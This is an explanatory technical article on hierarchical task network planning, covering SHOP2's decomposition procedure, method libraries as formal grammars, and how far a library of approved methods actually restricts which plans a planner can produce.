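# Restricting AI planners to approved procedures with hierarchical task network method libraries

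## Planning by goals and planning by written procedures

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing a course of action before anyone carries it out. A planner is a program that takes a description of the present situation, a list of available steps and the user's goal, and returns a sequence of steps that leads from the situation to the goal. The manual of SHOP3, a planner whose first version dates from 1999, gives manufacturing, space and deep-sea exploration, medical treatment and military operations as examples of areas where planning problems arise.

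In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, people who know a field write recipes for its activities, called methods. The planner may produce a plan only by applying these methods, one inside another, until every remaining step is something a machine or a person can do directly. All the methods available for a domain make up its method library. If somebody has reviewed and approved the library, every plan is a combination of approved methods, which would appeal to anyone uneasy about what an automated system might come up with. How much assurance this gives is harder to say, and depends on the difference between planning toward a goal and planning by procedure.

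### States, actions and goals

A classical planner is given a goal but no procedures for reaching it. The graduate textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) defines a classical domain as a finite set *S* of states, a finite set *A* of actions, and a function γ, where γ(*s*, *a*) is the state that results from taking action *a* in state *s*. The function is undefined where the action is impossible. A planning problem adds an initial state *s*₀ and a set of goal states *S*g. A plan is a finite sequence of actions, and it solves the problem if each action is possible in the state where it is taken and the last one leads to a goal state.

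Their running example is a toy harbour with two robots, three loading docks and three containers. A state is a list of facts, such as that robot r1 is at dock d1, that r1 is carrying nothing and that dock d3 is empty. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. A robot can move from one dock to another only if the docks are adjacent, the robot is at the first and the second is unoccupied. After the move, the robot is at the second dock, the first is free, the second is occupied and every other fact is unchanged.

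In planning by goals, any plan that reaches the goal is a solution, whatever steps it takes. A solution can therefore send a robot past a dock where nobody wants robots, unless someone has written that prohibition into the actions or the goal.

The model is also a simplification. It assumes that each action has exactly one outcome and that the world moves through discrete states, with no overlapping actions. In a classical model, "open door" turns a closed door into an open one. A real robot has to identify the type of door, grasp the knob, turn it, pull, and monitor what happens. Ghallab and colleagues concede that few if any real environments satisfy all the assumptions, though the errors may be tolerable if they are rare and mild. Standard HTN planners use the same model of states and actions, so their plans rely on the same simplifications.

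PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard language for writing classical planning problems and dates from the first International Planning Competition in 1998. *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2019) explains that its main purpose was to separate the "physics" of a domain from advice about how to solve problems in it. Competing planners would receive only the physics.

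### Tasks, methods and the decomposition tree

People seldom plan using only their knowledge of what is physically possible. Nau's lecture slides *Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2012) give the example of travelling to a distant place. A general-purpose planner has to search very many combinations of vehicles and routes, whereas an experienced traveller knows a few recipes. One is to buy a ticket, get to the local airport, fly, and get from the far airport to the final destination.

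An HTN planner works from such recipes. It represents states and actions as classical planning does, but it is given tasks to perform instead of a goal to reach. A task is an activity with a name and arguments. An action accomplishes a primitive task directly, while a compound task must be broken into subtasks, which may be primitive or compound. In its simplest form, a method consists of the compound task it applies to, the preconditions for using it, and the subtasks that replace the task.

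Nau, Au and colleagues (2003), in *SHOP2*, the paper that describes the planner of that name, introduce the idea with package delivery. Their example has four methods:

| Task | Preconditions | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Transport two packages, p and q | p and q are packages | Transport p; transport q |
| Transport package p | p is at x; its destination is y; truck t is available | Dispatch t to x; load p onto t; move t from x to y; return t |
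| Dispatch truck t to x | none | Reserve t; move t from home to x |
| Return truck t | none | Move t home; free t |

Loading, moving, reserving and freeing are actions. Reserving a truck deletes the fact that it is available, and freeing the truck restores that fact. Suppose package p1 is at location l1 and has to go to l3, and truck t1 is at home and available. Applying the methods until only actions remain gives this decomposition tree:

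```
transport p1
├── dispatch t1 to l1
│   ├── reserve t1                  (action)
│   └── move t1 from home to l1     (action)
├── load p1 onto t1                 (action)
├── move t1 from l1 to l3           (action)
└── return t1
    ├── move t1 from l3 to home     (action)
    └── free t1                     (action)
```

The plan is the six actions, read from top to bottom. The tree also records which method each action came from. Anyone asking why the truck drives home after the delivery can trace that step to the method for returning trucks, and that method to the one for transporting a package.

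No method in the example includes unloading, so the truck drives to l3 and then goes home with the package still on board. The step was presumably left out to keep the figure small, but its absence shows that the planner has no definition of "transport" beyond its methods. The task has no effects of its own, and nothing in the problem requires the package to end up at l3. A classical planner with that requirement as its goal would have to find an unloading action or report failure, while the HTN planner finishes once it has followed the methods.

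*HDDL* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2020) formally defines a solution to an HTN problem as a plan that meets two conditions. Some series of decompositions must lead from the initial tasks to the plan, and the plan's actions must be executable in some permitted order from the initial state. A problem may also specify a goal for the final state, but Höller and colleagues say it makes perfect sense to give none. Any executable sequence of actions that reaches the goal is a solution in classical planning, but in HTN planning the same sequence is a solution only if the methods can generate it.

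Methods also differ in how strictly they order their subtasks. A totally ordered method puts them in one fixed sequence, while a partially ordered method leaves some of the order open. Ghallab and colleagues give a partially ordered method for using a crane to load a container onto a robot. The robot drives to the dock and the crane lifts the container off its pile, in either order, before the crane loads the robot. The method therefore yields two plans, with the same three actions in different orders.

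Partial order also lets the planner interleave steps from different tasks. Nau's example is fetching two objects from the same place. If the method for fetching one object is to walk there, pick it up and walk back, a totally ordered planner makes two round trips, unless the author writes a special method for fetching both at once. With partially ordered methods, the planner can fetch both in one trip. In the delivery example, the two transport tasks are unordered and each yields six actions. If each delivery keeps its own sequence and its own truck, the twelve actions can interleave in 924 ways.

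Nau and colleagues write that methods generally describe the "standard operating procedures" that people would normally use in a domain. They add that most HTN practitioners find this closer to how users think than a bare list of actions. Methods were valued for this convenience and also for speed. In the experiments Nau and colleagues cite, planners with hand-written domain knowledge quickly solved problems orders of magnitude more complicated than planners given only the actions could typically handle. Control over what the planner might do came with these advantages but was not the main argument for using methods.

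Methods still restrict what a planner can do. Nau contrasts SHOP and SHOP2 with two other planners that use expert knowledge, TLPlan and TALplanner. For TLPlan and TALplanner, experts write rules that forbid certain steps, and the planner may try any others. SHOP and SHOP2 take only the steps that a method calls for. In a situation the experts did not anticipate, TLPlan can therefore still act, but SHOP2 has no method to follow and cannot produce a plan.

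### From NOAH to HDDL

Sacerdoti built the first HTN planner, NOAH, at SRI in California and described it in *A Structure For Plans and Behavior* (1975). NOAH was meant to store expertise about a field of work and pass it on to a person doing the job. It started from a one-step plan, "solve the given goal", and filled in more and more detail. *Generating Project Networks* (Tate, 1977) presented Nonlin, which was designed at Edinburgh to help people draw up project schedules. Unlike NOAH, which could not go back on its choice of method, Nonlin kept the alternatives for later use. One of Nonlin's recipes, for decorating a house, closely resembles a modern method. It breaks the work into six jobs, requires painting to come before the varnishing of the floors, and makes the plasterboard wait for rough wiring that other people are responsible for installing. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network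 Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) dates SIPE and O-Plan to 1984 and UMCP to 1994. *SHOP* (Nau, Cao and colleagues, 1999) then presented a simpler design with totally ordered methods, which plans tasks in the order they will be executed. SHOP2 added partial order, won one of the top four awards at the 2002 planning competition, and was fully described in 2003.

Researchers' view of method libraries changed over the same period. Around 2000, according to Höller and colleagues, they saw hierarchies almost exclusively as advice for speeding up the search. Many now treat the hierarchy as part of the definition of the domain. This difference matters a good deal when a library is meant as a restriction. A planner can ignore advice without changing which plans count as correct, but if the methods define the domain, a plan from outside the library is wrong even when it would work.

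A common language took longer. PDDL had features for hierarchical problems from the start, but no hierarchical planner entered the 1998 competition, and the features fell out of use. By 2019 almost no HTN planner could even read a problem written for another. HDDL, the Hierarchical Domain Definition Language, extends PDDL with declarations for compound tasks and methods, and it became the standard for the hierarchical track of the 2020 competition. In HDDL the delivery method looks roughly like this:

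```
(:method m-transport
  :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?x ?y - location)
  :task (transport ?p)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?x) (destination ?p ?y)
                     (available-truck ?t))
  :ordered-subtasks (and (dispatch ?t ?x) (load ?t ?p)
                         (move ?t ?x ?y) (return ?t ?y)))
```

Words with a question mark are variables, which the planner fills in with particular packages, trucks and places. HDDL requires authors to declare each compound task separately. In SHOP2's own language, a compound task exists because a method mentions it. Höller and colleagues point out the drawback that if an author forgets to define an action, the file still passes as valid and the missing action is treated as a compound task. HDDL is still being used and extended. *HDDL 2.1* (2023) proposes an extension for tasks that take time, and *HDDLGym* (2025) is a tool for studying multi-agent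 problems written in HDDL.

### Three questions about a library of approved methods

Confining a planner to a library may not give its owner any assurance beyond what they could get by letting the planner search freely and checking each finished plan. A checker can also apply rules of conduct, and it applies them to the finished plan, whereas the library's reviewers have to judge methods before anyone has combined them.

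Because it is restricted to its method library, an HTN planner may fail where a classical planner would find a plan. Sometimes this is intended, as with a shuttle bus that must keep to one route, an example from Ghallab and colleagues. Sometimes whoever wrote the methods overlooked a case. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (2025) describes the need for a complete and correct set of methods as a major obstacle to the adoption of HTN planning.

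A domain expert typically writes the methods in the library (Ghallab, Nau and colleagues, 2025, *Learning HTN Methods*), and experts make mistakes. At the 2000 planning competition, the SHOP team wrote its domain descriptions by hand and got two of them wrong. SHOP returned incorrect plans for some of the problems in those domains, and the judges disqualified it from both.

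## How SHOP2 builds a plan using only its methods

The mistakes that cost SHOP two domains at the 2000 competition were in its domain descriptions, and the planning procedure itself worked as designed. SHOP2's procedure is only about twenty lines long, and those lines determine exactly how a library restricts the plans. The inputs are an initial state *s*, a set *T* of tasks to perform, and a domain description *D* containing the methods and actions. Slightly condensed, the version that Nau and colleagues published is:

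```
 1  plan := empty
 2  open := the tasks in T that need not wait for another task
 3  repeat:
 4     if T is empty, return plan
 5     choose a task t from open
 6     if t is primitive:
 7        A := actions in D that match t and are possible in s
 8        if A is empty, fail
 9        choose an action a from A
10        change s according to the effects of a
11        add a to the end of plan
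12        remove t from T
13        open := the tasks in T that need not wait for another task
14     if t is compound:
15        M := methods in D whose head matches t and whose
               precondition holds in s
16        if M is empty, fail
17        choose a method m from M
18        replace t in T with the subtasks of m
19        if m has subtasks, open := those subtasks of m that
               need not wait for another task
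20        otherwise, open := the tasks in T that need not wait
```

The planner may only pick tasks from the list *open*. If the task is primitive, the planner looks for a matching action, one whose expression becomes identical to the task's once the variables in both have values. The action's preconditions must also hold in the current state. The planner then updates the state, adds the action to the plan and removes the task. Since SHOP2 adds actions in the order they will be carried out, the current state is always the one the next action will start from.

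If the task is compound, the planner needs a method. The head of a method is the task pattern it applies to, such as "transport package p". At line 15 the planner collects every method whose head matches the task and whose precondition holds. It can collect the same method several times, because a condition such as "truck t is available" may be true of several trucks. At line 18 the planner replaces the task with the method's subtasks, and any task that had to come after the original must now come after them. A method may have no subtasks. In one of Nau and colleagues' examples, a method for transporting a passenger does nothing if the passenger is already at the destination.

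Under line 19, after the planner applies a method, it must work on that method's subtasks, and their subtasks in turn, until it reaches an action, before turning to other tasks. This ensures that the method's precondition still holds when its first action takes place.

The printed procedure makes the right choice at lines 5, 9 and 17, but a real program has to search for it. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning in Common Lisp* (Goldman and Kuter, 2019) explains that SHOP2 tries the first option and, if that leads to failure, undoes its changes to the state, goes back to the latest choice and tries the next option. It tries a task's methods in the order they appear in the file. The planner fails only when it has no options left.

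### Two packages and two trucks

Nau and colleagues' delivery example has two packages and two trucks. Package p1 is at l1 and has to go to l3, while p2 is at l2 and has to go to l4. Trucks t1 and t2 are both at home and available. The initial task list has a single entry, to transport both packages. Suppose that loading replaces the fact that a package is at some place with the fact that it is in the truck, as boarding does for passengers elsewhere in the same paper. One possible run then goes as follows, with the facts as they stand after each step:

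| Step | Task taken up | Handled by | t1 is at | t2 is at | p1 is | p2 is | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transport p1 and p2 | method | home | home | at l1 | at l2 | t1, t2 |
| 2 | Transport p1 (with t1) | method | home | home | at l1 | at l2 | t1, t2 |
| 3 | Dispatch t1 to l1 | method | home | home | at l1 | at l2 | t1, t2 |
| 4 | Reserve t1 | action | home | home | at l1 | at l2 | t2 |
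| 5 | Transport p2 (with t2) | method | home | home | at l1 | at l2 | t2 |
| 6 | Dispatch t2 to l2 | method | home | home | at l1 | at l2 | t2 |
| 7 | Reserve t2 | action | home | home | at l1 | at l2 | none |
| 8 | Move t1 from home to l1 | action | l1 | home | at l1 | at l2 | none |
| 9 | Load p1 onto t1 | action | l1 | home | in t1 | at l2 | none |
| 10 | Move t1 from l1 to l3 | action | l3 | home | in t1 | at l2 | none |
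| 11 | Move t2 from home to l2 | action | l3 | l2 | in t1 | at l2 | none |
| 12 | Load p2 onto t2 | action | l3 | l2 | in t1 | in t2 | none |
| 13 | Move t2 from l2 to l4 | action | l3 | l4 | in t1 | in t2 | none |
| 14 | Return t1 | method | l3 | l4 | in t1 | in t2 | none |
| 15 | Move t1 from l3 to home | action | home | l4 | in t1 | in t2 | none |
| 16 | Free t1 | action | home | l4 | in t1 | in t2 | t1 |
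| 17 | Return t2 | method | home | l4 | in t1 | in t2 | t1 |
| 18 | Move t2 from l4 to home | action | home | home | in t1 | in t2 | t1 |
| 19 | Free t2 | action | home | home | in t1 | in t2 | t1, t2 |

Applying a method never changes the state, so only the twelve actions alter any facts, and those twelve actions are the plan.

At step 2 both trucks satisfy the precondition, and the planner happens to pick t1. The second delivery is still waiting, but line 19 keeps it off the open list, so the planner has to go from transporting p1 to dispatching t1, and then to reserving t1, before it can start on p2. When the planner takes up the second delivery at step 5, t1 is no longer available, so only t2 satisfies the precondition.

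Nau and colleagues write that the reservation ensures the second delivery will use t2, but this is true only while t1 is reserved. The planner could also finish the first delivery, including freeing t1, before starting the second. Both trucks would then be available, and t1 could make both trips. The same four methods therefore allow plans with either one truck or two.

Without t2, the run would fail at step 5, because no available truck satisfies the precondition and *M* is empty. The planner would go back to its last choice and continue with the first delivery instead. If it tried the second delivery first at every opportunity, it would fail five times before t1 was free. t1 could then deliver the second package too.

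Backtracking does not help when a method is wrong. In the published figure, the transport method passes the pick-up location to the task of returning the truck, so t1 is supposed to drive home from l1. The plan drawn from these methods has it drive home from l3, where it is. If moving a truck requires it to be at the starting point, a planner using the printed methods would fail at step 15, whichever truck and order it tried. Otherwise, it would accept the move and record t1 as being both at l3 and at home.

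### Where an action can come from

Only line 11 makes the plan longer. The action it adds must match the task *t* (line 7), and *t* comes from the open list, which contains only members of *T*. The set *T* starts as the initial task list and gains members only at line 18, which adds the subtasks of a method from the library. Every action in a finished plan therefore matches either a task on the initial list or a subtask in some method. SHOP2 also forbids two actions with the same name, so the planner cannot match a task to a different kind of action from the one the task's author intended.

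SHOP2 tries an action only when a method or the initial task list calls for it, whereas a classical planner might try any action whose preconditions hold. Adding an unloading action to the delivery domain would therefore change nothing unless a method or the initial task list called for it.

An HTN planner can also include an action simply because a method lists it. Goldman and Kuter mention a protocol for stroke patients that includes giving aspirin. An HTN planner would include that step because it is in the protocol, while a planner working toward a goal would first need a description of what aspirin achieves.

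The restriction has two limits. First, the initial task list may contain actions as well as compound tasks, and SHOP2 will carry out those actions without consulting any method. Whoever writes the problem can therefore bypass the library unless something outside the planner prevents it. Second, methods usually fix the names of the actions but not the objects involved. The transport method specifies that a truck moves from one place to another, and the facts in the current state determine which truck and which places. Approving a method therefore approves its use with every combination of objects that satisfies its precondition.

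### What soundness and completeness mean here

A planning procedure is sound if every plan it returns is a solution, and complete if it finds a solution whenever one exists. According to Nau and colleagues, SHOP2's procedure is both across a large set of planning problems, meaning that if a set of methods and actions can generate a solution to a problem, the procedure is guaranteed to generate a correct plan.

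The guarantee is relative to the domain description. A plan that brings both packages back home in the trucks counts as correct, because the methods generate it and every action in it is possible. A planner that reports failure because nobody wrote a method for a closed road is still complete. Nau and colleagues point out that the proof does not establish whether a domain description represents the intended domain. After the 2000 competition, they wrote a program to translate PDDL actions into SHOP2's language, which gave them a correct starting point, but they still had to add the domain knowledge by hand.

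In *But It Was True When I Checked*, Oates (2026) proves an exact version of the claim for problems in which particular objects have already replaced all variables and each precondition is a list of facts that must all be true. Besides the usual conditions for an HTN solution, he requires every method's precondition to hold immediately before that method's first action. SHOP2's rule for choosing tasks can produce exactly the action sequences of the solutions that meet all these conditions.

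The proof first shows that every SHOP2 run yields a solution. After applying a method, SHOP2 works only on that method's subtasks until it executes an action. The state does not change in the meantime, so the precondition SHOP2 checked must still hold at the first action. Oates then shows that SHOP2 can find every solution. He takes an arbitrary solution and replays it. Before each action, he applies all the methods whose first action it is, starting from the top of the decomposition tree. SHOP2's rule permits each of these steps.

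A program may fail to find a successful run even when one exists, because depth-first search can follow one branch forever. If a method for reaching a distant place sends the truck to a neighbouring place and then applies the same task again, the search may keep moving the truck between two towns and never try the road that leads out. The SHOP3 manual notes that in some domains the planner stops if it uses iterative deepening, which searches to a fixed depth and then starts again with a greater one, but runs indefinitely under other settings. No setting can solve the problem entirely, because HTN problems can encode questions that no program can always answer, so no planner can recognise every problem that has no solution.

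### What else is in the library

SHOP2 accepts much more complex preconditions than Oates's lists of facts. A SHOP2 library can contain rules of inference, arithmetic, instructions about the order of search, and calls to other programs. These affect which methods apply, which objects the planner uses, and which of several possible plans it returns, so two libraries with identical recipes can produce different plans. None of them lets the planner add an action that no method lists.

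An axiom is a rule for inferring facts that the state does not list. *Documentation for JSHOP2* (Ilghami, 2006), the manual for a Java version of SHOP2, gives an example axiom that defines walking distance as two miles from home in good weather and one mile otherwise. A method for going on foot might have "within walking distance" as its only precondition. Changing the two miles to three would then change the plans without any edit to the method.

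The way an axiom is written also affects which options the planner finds. Suppose a truck counts as usable if the company owns it or has rented it, and the company owns t1 and has rented t2. If the author writes this as one axiom with two alternatives, the planner treats it as an if-then-else and finds only t1, but it finds both trucks if the author writes two separate axioms. The SHOP3 manual explains this difference and a similar one for methods. One method can have several branches, each with its own precondition and subtasks, and the planner uses a later branch only if the preconditions of all the earlier ones fail. In the manual's example, a person with both a fork and a spoon always eats with the fork if the two are branches of one method, but may use either if they are separate methods.

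SHOP2 treats "not *a*" as true whenever it cannot prove *a*. This is safe if the state and the axioms contain everything relevant, and Goldman and Kuter say the planner assumes they do. Nau and colleagues print the library they used for a competition domain in which aircraft carry passengers between cities. One of its methods may call an aircraft away from a city only if nobody there is waiting to travel elsewhere. An axiom defines a waiting passenger as someone who is in the city and whose goal is a different city. If the person entering the data omits a passenger's goal, the planner cannot prove that the passenger is waiting, and the aircraft may leave without them. Adding an axiom can also eliminate plans, because fewer "not" conditions are true when the planner can prove more.

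Small differences in the arithmetic of preconditions can also decide the plan. In the same library, the method for moving an aircraft at its slower speed flies the aircraft if the fuel on board is greater than the distance times the rate of consumption, and otherwise refuels it first. The method for the flight itself only requires the fuel to be greater than or equal to that product, so an aircraft with exactly enough fuel stops to refuel when it could have left at once. If its tank is already full, it cannot leave at all, because the refuelling method applies only to a tank with room in it. The faster speed uses more fuel and fails for the same reason. The planner therefore cannot plan a flight that the aircraft could make, because the first method uses ">" instead of ">=".

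When the user wants a single plan, the search order determines which one SHOP2 returns. Method authors can control this order with a "sort-by" rule, which ranks the different ways of satisfying a precondition. In the aircraft library, if several aircraft are already in the passenger's city, the planner first tries the one with the most people on board. If an aircraft has to come from elsewhere, it first tries the one with the lowest weighted combination of time and fuel, with the weights set in each problem. With the same methods, a high weight on time may lead the planner to choose a distant aircraft that can leave immediately over a closer one that must refuel.

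Sorting does not rule out any plan, because the planner can still come back to the options it ranked lower. The related instruction ":first" does rule out plans, because it makes the planner consider only the first set of values that satisfies the precondition, even if those values do not lead to a plan and others would have. The order of the methods in the file also has an effect, and Goldman and Kuter describe it as a way for users to express preferences. Domain authors rely on order so heavily that the SHOP3 manual says its random search mode is not for normal domains. A user can instead request the lowest-cost plan, which depends on the costs that the domain author assigned to the actions, with a default of 1.

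Some actions exist only for the planner's bookkeeping. Their names begin with two exclamation marks, and SHOP3 leaves them out of its short printout of a plan. The aircraft library has one that has no preconditions and adds whatever facts a method passes to it. Before an aircraft leaves to collect a passenger, this action records the aircraft's destination, and the planner will not then send that aircraft to a different city for someone else. Someone reading the short printout might not see why the planner passed over a nearby aircraft.

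Calls to outside programs are the least predictable part of a method library. At the 2002 competition, SHOP2 called a library of graph algorithms to compute shortest paths. Nau and colleagues say that methods could in principle have done this, but external functions ran faster. Goldman and Kuter's company connected the planner to a navigation library, which planned routes and looked up ground elevation so that aircraft could fly safely. In such a system, much of the route comes from software that no reviewer of the methods has read. SHOP3 can also send a condition to an external source such as a database, and it checks its own record of the state only if that source returns nothing. A change in the database can therefore change the plan even when the method library and the initial state stay the same.

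These calls can contain any code. The restriction to approved methods covers the actions in the plan, but not what a called program does during planning. Even harmless code can interfere with planning. The SHOP3 manual warns that Lisp's usual printing function returns a value that counts as false, so an author who adds a debugging print statement to a precondition can accidentally disable the method. In the Java version, all calls to an external function share one object, and Ilghami advises authors not to store data in it. Data stored during one call could affect the answer to the next. When SHOP2 backtracks, it undoes the changes to its own state, but the outside program keeps whatever it stored on the abandoned branch.

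## Which plans a method library allows

SHOP2 can add an action only if a method or the initial task list calls for it, but this rule alone does not determine how many plans a library allows. One library may allow only two plans, while another with no more methods allows infinitely many.

A method library can be thought of as a grammar. A grammar of English has rules such as "a sentence may consist of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase", and a speaker can apply the rules until only words remain. In a library, compound tasks correspond to phrases, actions to words and methods to rules, so a plan corresponds to a sentence. A sequence of actions that the methods cannot produce is ungrammatical, even if every action in it is possible and the sequence achieves the desired result.

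### From Phoenix to San Francisco

Kambhampati, Mali and Srivastava (1998), in *Hybrid Planning for Partially Hierarchical Domains*, use the example of someone in Phoenix who wants to be in San Francisco. The traveller can get into a bus or a train, buy a ticket for either, get out at the destination, or hitch-hike. Written as grammar rules, the methods are roughly these:

```
travel       →  go by bus
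travel       →  go by train
go by bus    →  get into bus, buy bus ticket, get out of bus
go by train  →  buy train ticket, get into train, get out of train
```

The paper gives the order of steps only for the bus, where the traveller buys the ticket on board. The train rule above assumes that train passengers buy theirs before boarding. The bus method also requires the traveller to stay on the bus and keep the ticket until the end of the journey.

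No method mentions hitch-hiking, although it is one of the actions. The actions themselves do not make a ticket necessary for riding, either. A classical planner with the goal of being in San Francisco could therefore return any of these sequences:

| Actions | Can the methods produce this plan? |
|---|---|
| Get into bus, buy bus ticket, get out of bus | Yes |
| Buy train ticket, get into train, get out of train | Yes |
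| Get into bus, get out of bus | No, the bus method includes a ticket |
| Get into train, get out of train | No, the train method includes a ticket |
| Hitch-hike | No, it is in no method |
| Buy train ticket, hitch-hike | No, it is in no method |
| Buy bus ticket, get into bus, get out of bus | No, the bus method puts boarding first |

The full list of solutions is infinite, because the traveller could hitch-hike back to Phoenix and start again, but the travel library allows only two of them. *An Introduction to Hierarchical Task Network (HTN) Planning* (Bercher and Höller, 2018) gives similar examples of classical solutions with unnecessary steps, for a truck that has to take one package from A to B. In one, the truck drives to B and back before it picks up the package, and in another it picks the package up, puts it down and picks it up again.

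Kambhampati and colleagues treat methods as the library author's prescriptions for what makes a good plan. On their account, a plan respects the *user intent* if it achieves the goal and the methods provided for that goal can produce it. The author of the travel library excluded hitch-hiking and fare-dodging by leaving them out of the methods, without having to write a rule against them. To permit hitch-hiking, the author need only add a one-line method that replaces "travel" with "hitch-hike".

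Method authors can also use conditions to exclude plans they consider unacceptable. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, give the example of someone who needs to be in New York and could drive there, but has no driving licence. The traveller could eventually get there by taking lessons and passing the test first. An author who doesn't want that plan can make the driving method apply only to travellers who already have a licence.

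Inferring intent from what a library leaves out is risky because a deliberate omission looks the same as an oversight. In the case of the last plan in the table, perhaps only the driver sells bus tickets, or perhaps the library's author never thought about buying one in advance. The same problem arises with what a library includes. The delivery library in Nau and colleagues' paper produces plans that leave the package on the truck, and by this definition such a plan respects the user intent unless someone has stated a separate goal.

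### A complete planner and a complete library

When an HTN planner does not find a plan, the cause may be either the planner or the library. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of completeness. *Planner completeness* means that the planner can return every solution that the methods can produce. *Library completeness*, which they call schema completeness, means that the methods cover every desirable plan for every problem of interest. If the methods can produce a train plan but not a hitch-hiking plan, a complete planner must be able to find the train plan but need not propose hitch-hiking.

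Researchers can prove planner completeness, and Oates's result about SHOP2 is an example. But library completeness depends on what people want, and the planner doesn't have that information. Someone therefore has to look for gaps by working through the library interactively, which Kambhampati and colleagues warn can be quite tedious. They were surprised by how little acknowledgment of this need they found in the literature on HTN applications. The only exception they name is Chien's work on image processing for NASA.

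A gap in a method library may be hard to notice if the library still produces some plan. De Silva, Padgham and Sardina, in *HTN-Like Solutions for Classical Planning Problems*, describe a Mars rover that analyses soil and sends the results to its lander. The method for sending results opens a connection, transmits and closes the connection, so a rover that has to examine two places opens and closes it twice. Leaving the connection open in between would save two steps and, they assume, use almost no power. The library solves the problem but is incomplete, because its method for a soil experiment does not allow this better plan.

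Library completeness concerns only whether acceptable plans are missing, so a library that allowed every possible plan would be complete but give no protection. Anyone who relies on a library as a restriction also needs to know that it allows *only* acceptable plans. For Kambhampati and colleagues this is true by definition, because they treat the methods as the standard of what is acceptable. A reviewer deciding whether to approve the methods cannot use them as the standard.

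### Plans as a formal language

In computer science, a language is a set of sequences of symbols. Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2014), in *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems*, treat actions as the symbols, so that all the solutions to a planning problem form a language. They use the following relationship in several of their proofs:

*plans of an HTN problem = sequences the methods can produce ∩ sequences that are executable*

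The symbol ∩ means that a plan must be in both sets. The model has no method preconditions, and adding them would only remove more plans. A library can therefore only select from sequences that are possible without it.

Computer scientists rank languages by how much memory a machine needs to recognise them. A language is *regular* if a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise it. A classical planning problem is such a machine because it has finitely many states and accepts any action sequence that ends in a goal state. Its language is therefore always regular.

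STRIPS, the simplest form of classical planning, cannot even describe every regular language. *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2016) shows that STRIPS cannot require a planner to perform the same action exactly three times. Suppose the action is ringing a bell. A STRIPS action always has the same effects, so the second and third rings make the same facts true or false as the first did, which changes nothing. Any goal that accepts three rings therefore also accepts one. An HTN method can require three rings by listing the action three times.

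The 2016 paper has a similar example with three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*. A library can allow every order except *abc*, with one method for each of the other five. In STRIPS, any problem that accepts those five orders must also accept *abc*. The five orders are possible only if *b* can follow *a* and neither prevents *c*, and the same kind of reasoning shows that *abc* reaches the goal. Classical planners can overcome both limits if actions may have conditional effects, which depend on the current state. A ring can then turn "rung once" into "rung twice", and classical planning can describe every regular language.

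Totally ordered HTN problems can describe every *context-free* language, and nothing beyond that. These languages allow nesting of any depth, like matching brackets in a formula. For example, a road crew might have this method for closing a lane:

```
close lane  →  put down a cone, close lane, pick up a cone
close lane  →  put down a cone, pick up a cone
```

Every plan puts down some number of cones and then picks up the same number. A machine with a fixed number of states cannot check this for every possible number, because it runs out of states to count with. Real road crews have a limited number of cones, though, and a classical domain with conditional effects could count up to any fixed maximum.

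Partially ordered methods can allow sets of plans that no context-free grammar describes. Suppose a task consists of two unordered subtasks, one of which becomes *a* then *b* and the other *c* then *d*. A grammar that puts one subtask before the other produces only *abcd* and *cdab*, but a partially ordered method also allows plans such as *acbd*, where the planner switches between the subtasks. An author could list all six possible orders in this small case, but Höller and colleagues prove that this does not work in general. Their proof uses two subtasks that each resemble the cone example and can interleave freely. The plans for any HTN problem still form a *context-sensitive* language, which a machine can recognise with memory proportional to the length of the sequence.

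| Kind of problem | Sets of plans it can describe |
|---|---|
| STRIPS | Some regular languages |
| Classical with conditional effects | All regular languages |
| HTN without recursion | All finite sets of plans |
| HTN, totally ordered | All context-free languages |
| HTN, partially ordered | All context-free languages and some context-sensitive ones beyond them |

Many libraries need only totally ordered subtasks. In *Parsing-based Planner for Totally Ordered HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, Pantůčková and Barták count 24 totally ordered domains among the 33 used in the 2020 hierarchical planning competition. Their planner reads the methods as grammar rules and generates candidate plans with an Earley parser, a standard tool for context-free grammars. Checking whether the methods could have produced a given plan corresponds to checking whether a sentence is grammatical, and the difficulty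 depends on the kind of grammar.

At the other extreme, Lauer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Always Told My Mom That Order Is Overrated*, study methods that leave their subtasks unordered. The methods then determine how many times each action occurs, and the planner may use any executable order. Lauer and colleagues show that even this form can describe sets of plans that STRIPS cannot. But it may be too weak a restriction. If the bus method were unordered, a plan could contain all three approved steps and still have the traveller get in, get out in San Francisco and only then buy a ticket, unless something in the actions prevented it.

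### More expressive, but with fewer plans

Erol and colleagues proved that HTN planning is strictly more expressive than STRIPS, which means that an author can choose methods to describe sets of plans that STRIPS cannot. A particular method library still restricts the planner, because it describes only one set of plans.

In the bell example, if ringing is always possible, the executable sequences contain any number of rings, including none. A STRIPS goal can only distinguish between not ringing the bell and ringing it at least once. An HTN author can allow only the plan with exactly three rings, so the extra expressiveness makes a tighter restriction possible.

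Every plan a method library allows is an executable action sequence. These plans are guaranteed to be among the classical planner's solutions only if the HTN problem requires the same goal, and the delivery example has no goal.

### A library that restricts nothing

Because HTN planning is so expressive, an author can also write a library that rules out nothing at all. Erol and colleagues show how to do this for any STRIPS domain. They use a single compound task, here "achieve", and give it one method for each action and one method for stopping. For the journey to San Francisco, a slightly simplified version is:

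```
achieve  →  get into any vehicle, achieve
achieve  →  buy any ticket, achieve
achieve  →  get out of any vehicle anywhere, achieve
achieve  →  hitch-hike anywhere, achieve
achieve  →  nothing, if the traveller is in San Francisco
```

To hitch-hike, the planner applies the fourth method and then the last. To ride the bus without a ticket, it applies the first, the third and the last. In the same way, it can produce any executable sequence that ends in San Francisco, including every row of the earlier table. Since it can stop only in San Francisco, its solutions are exactly those of a classical planner. In Erol and colleagues' version, the stopping method contains a dummy action that has no effect, and the goal is a condition on the initial task, but the result is the same.

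Each of these methods adds one action and at most one further task. Erol and colleagues compare them to right-linear grammars, which have rules of the same form and generate exactly the regular languages.

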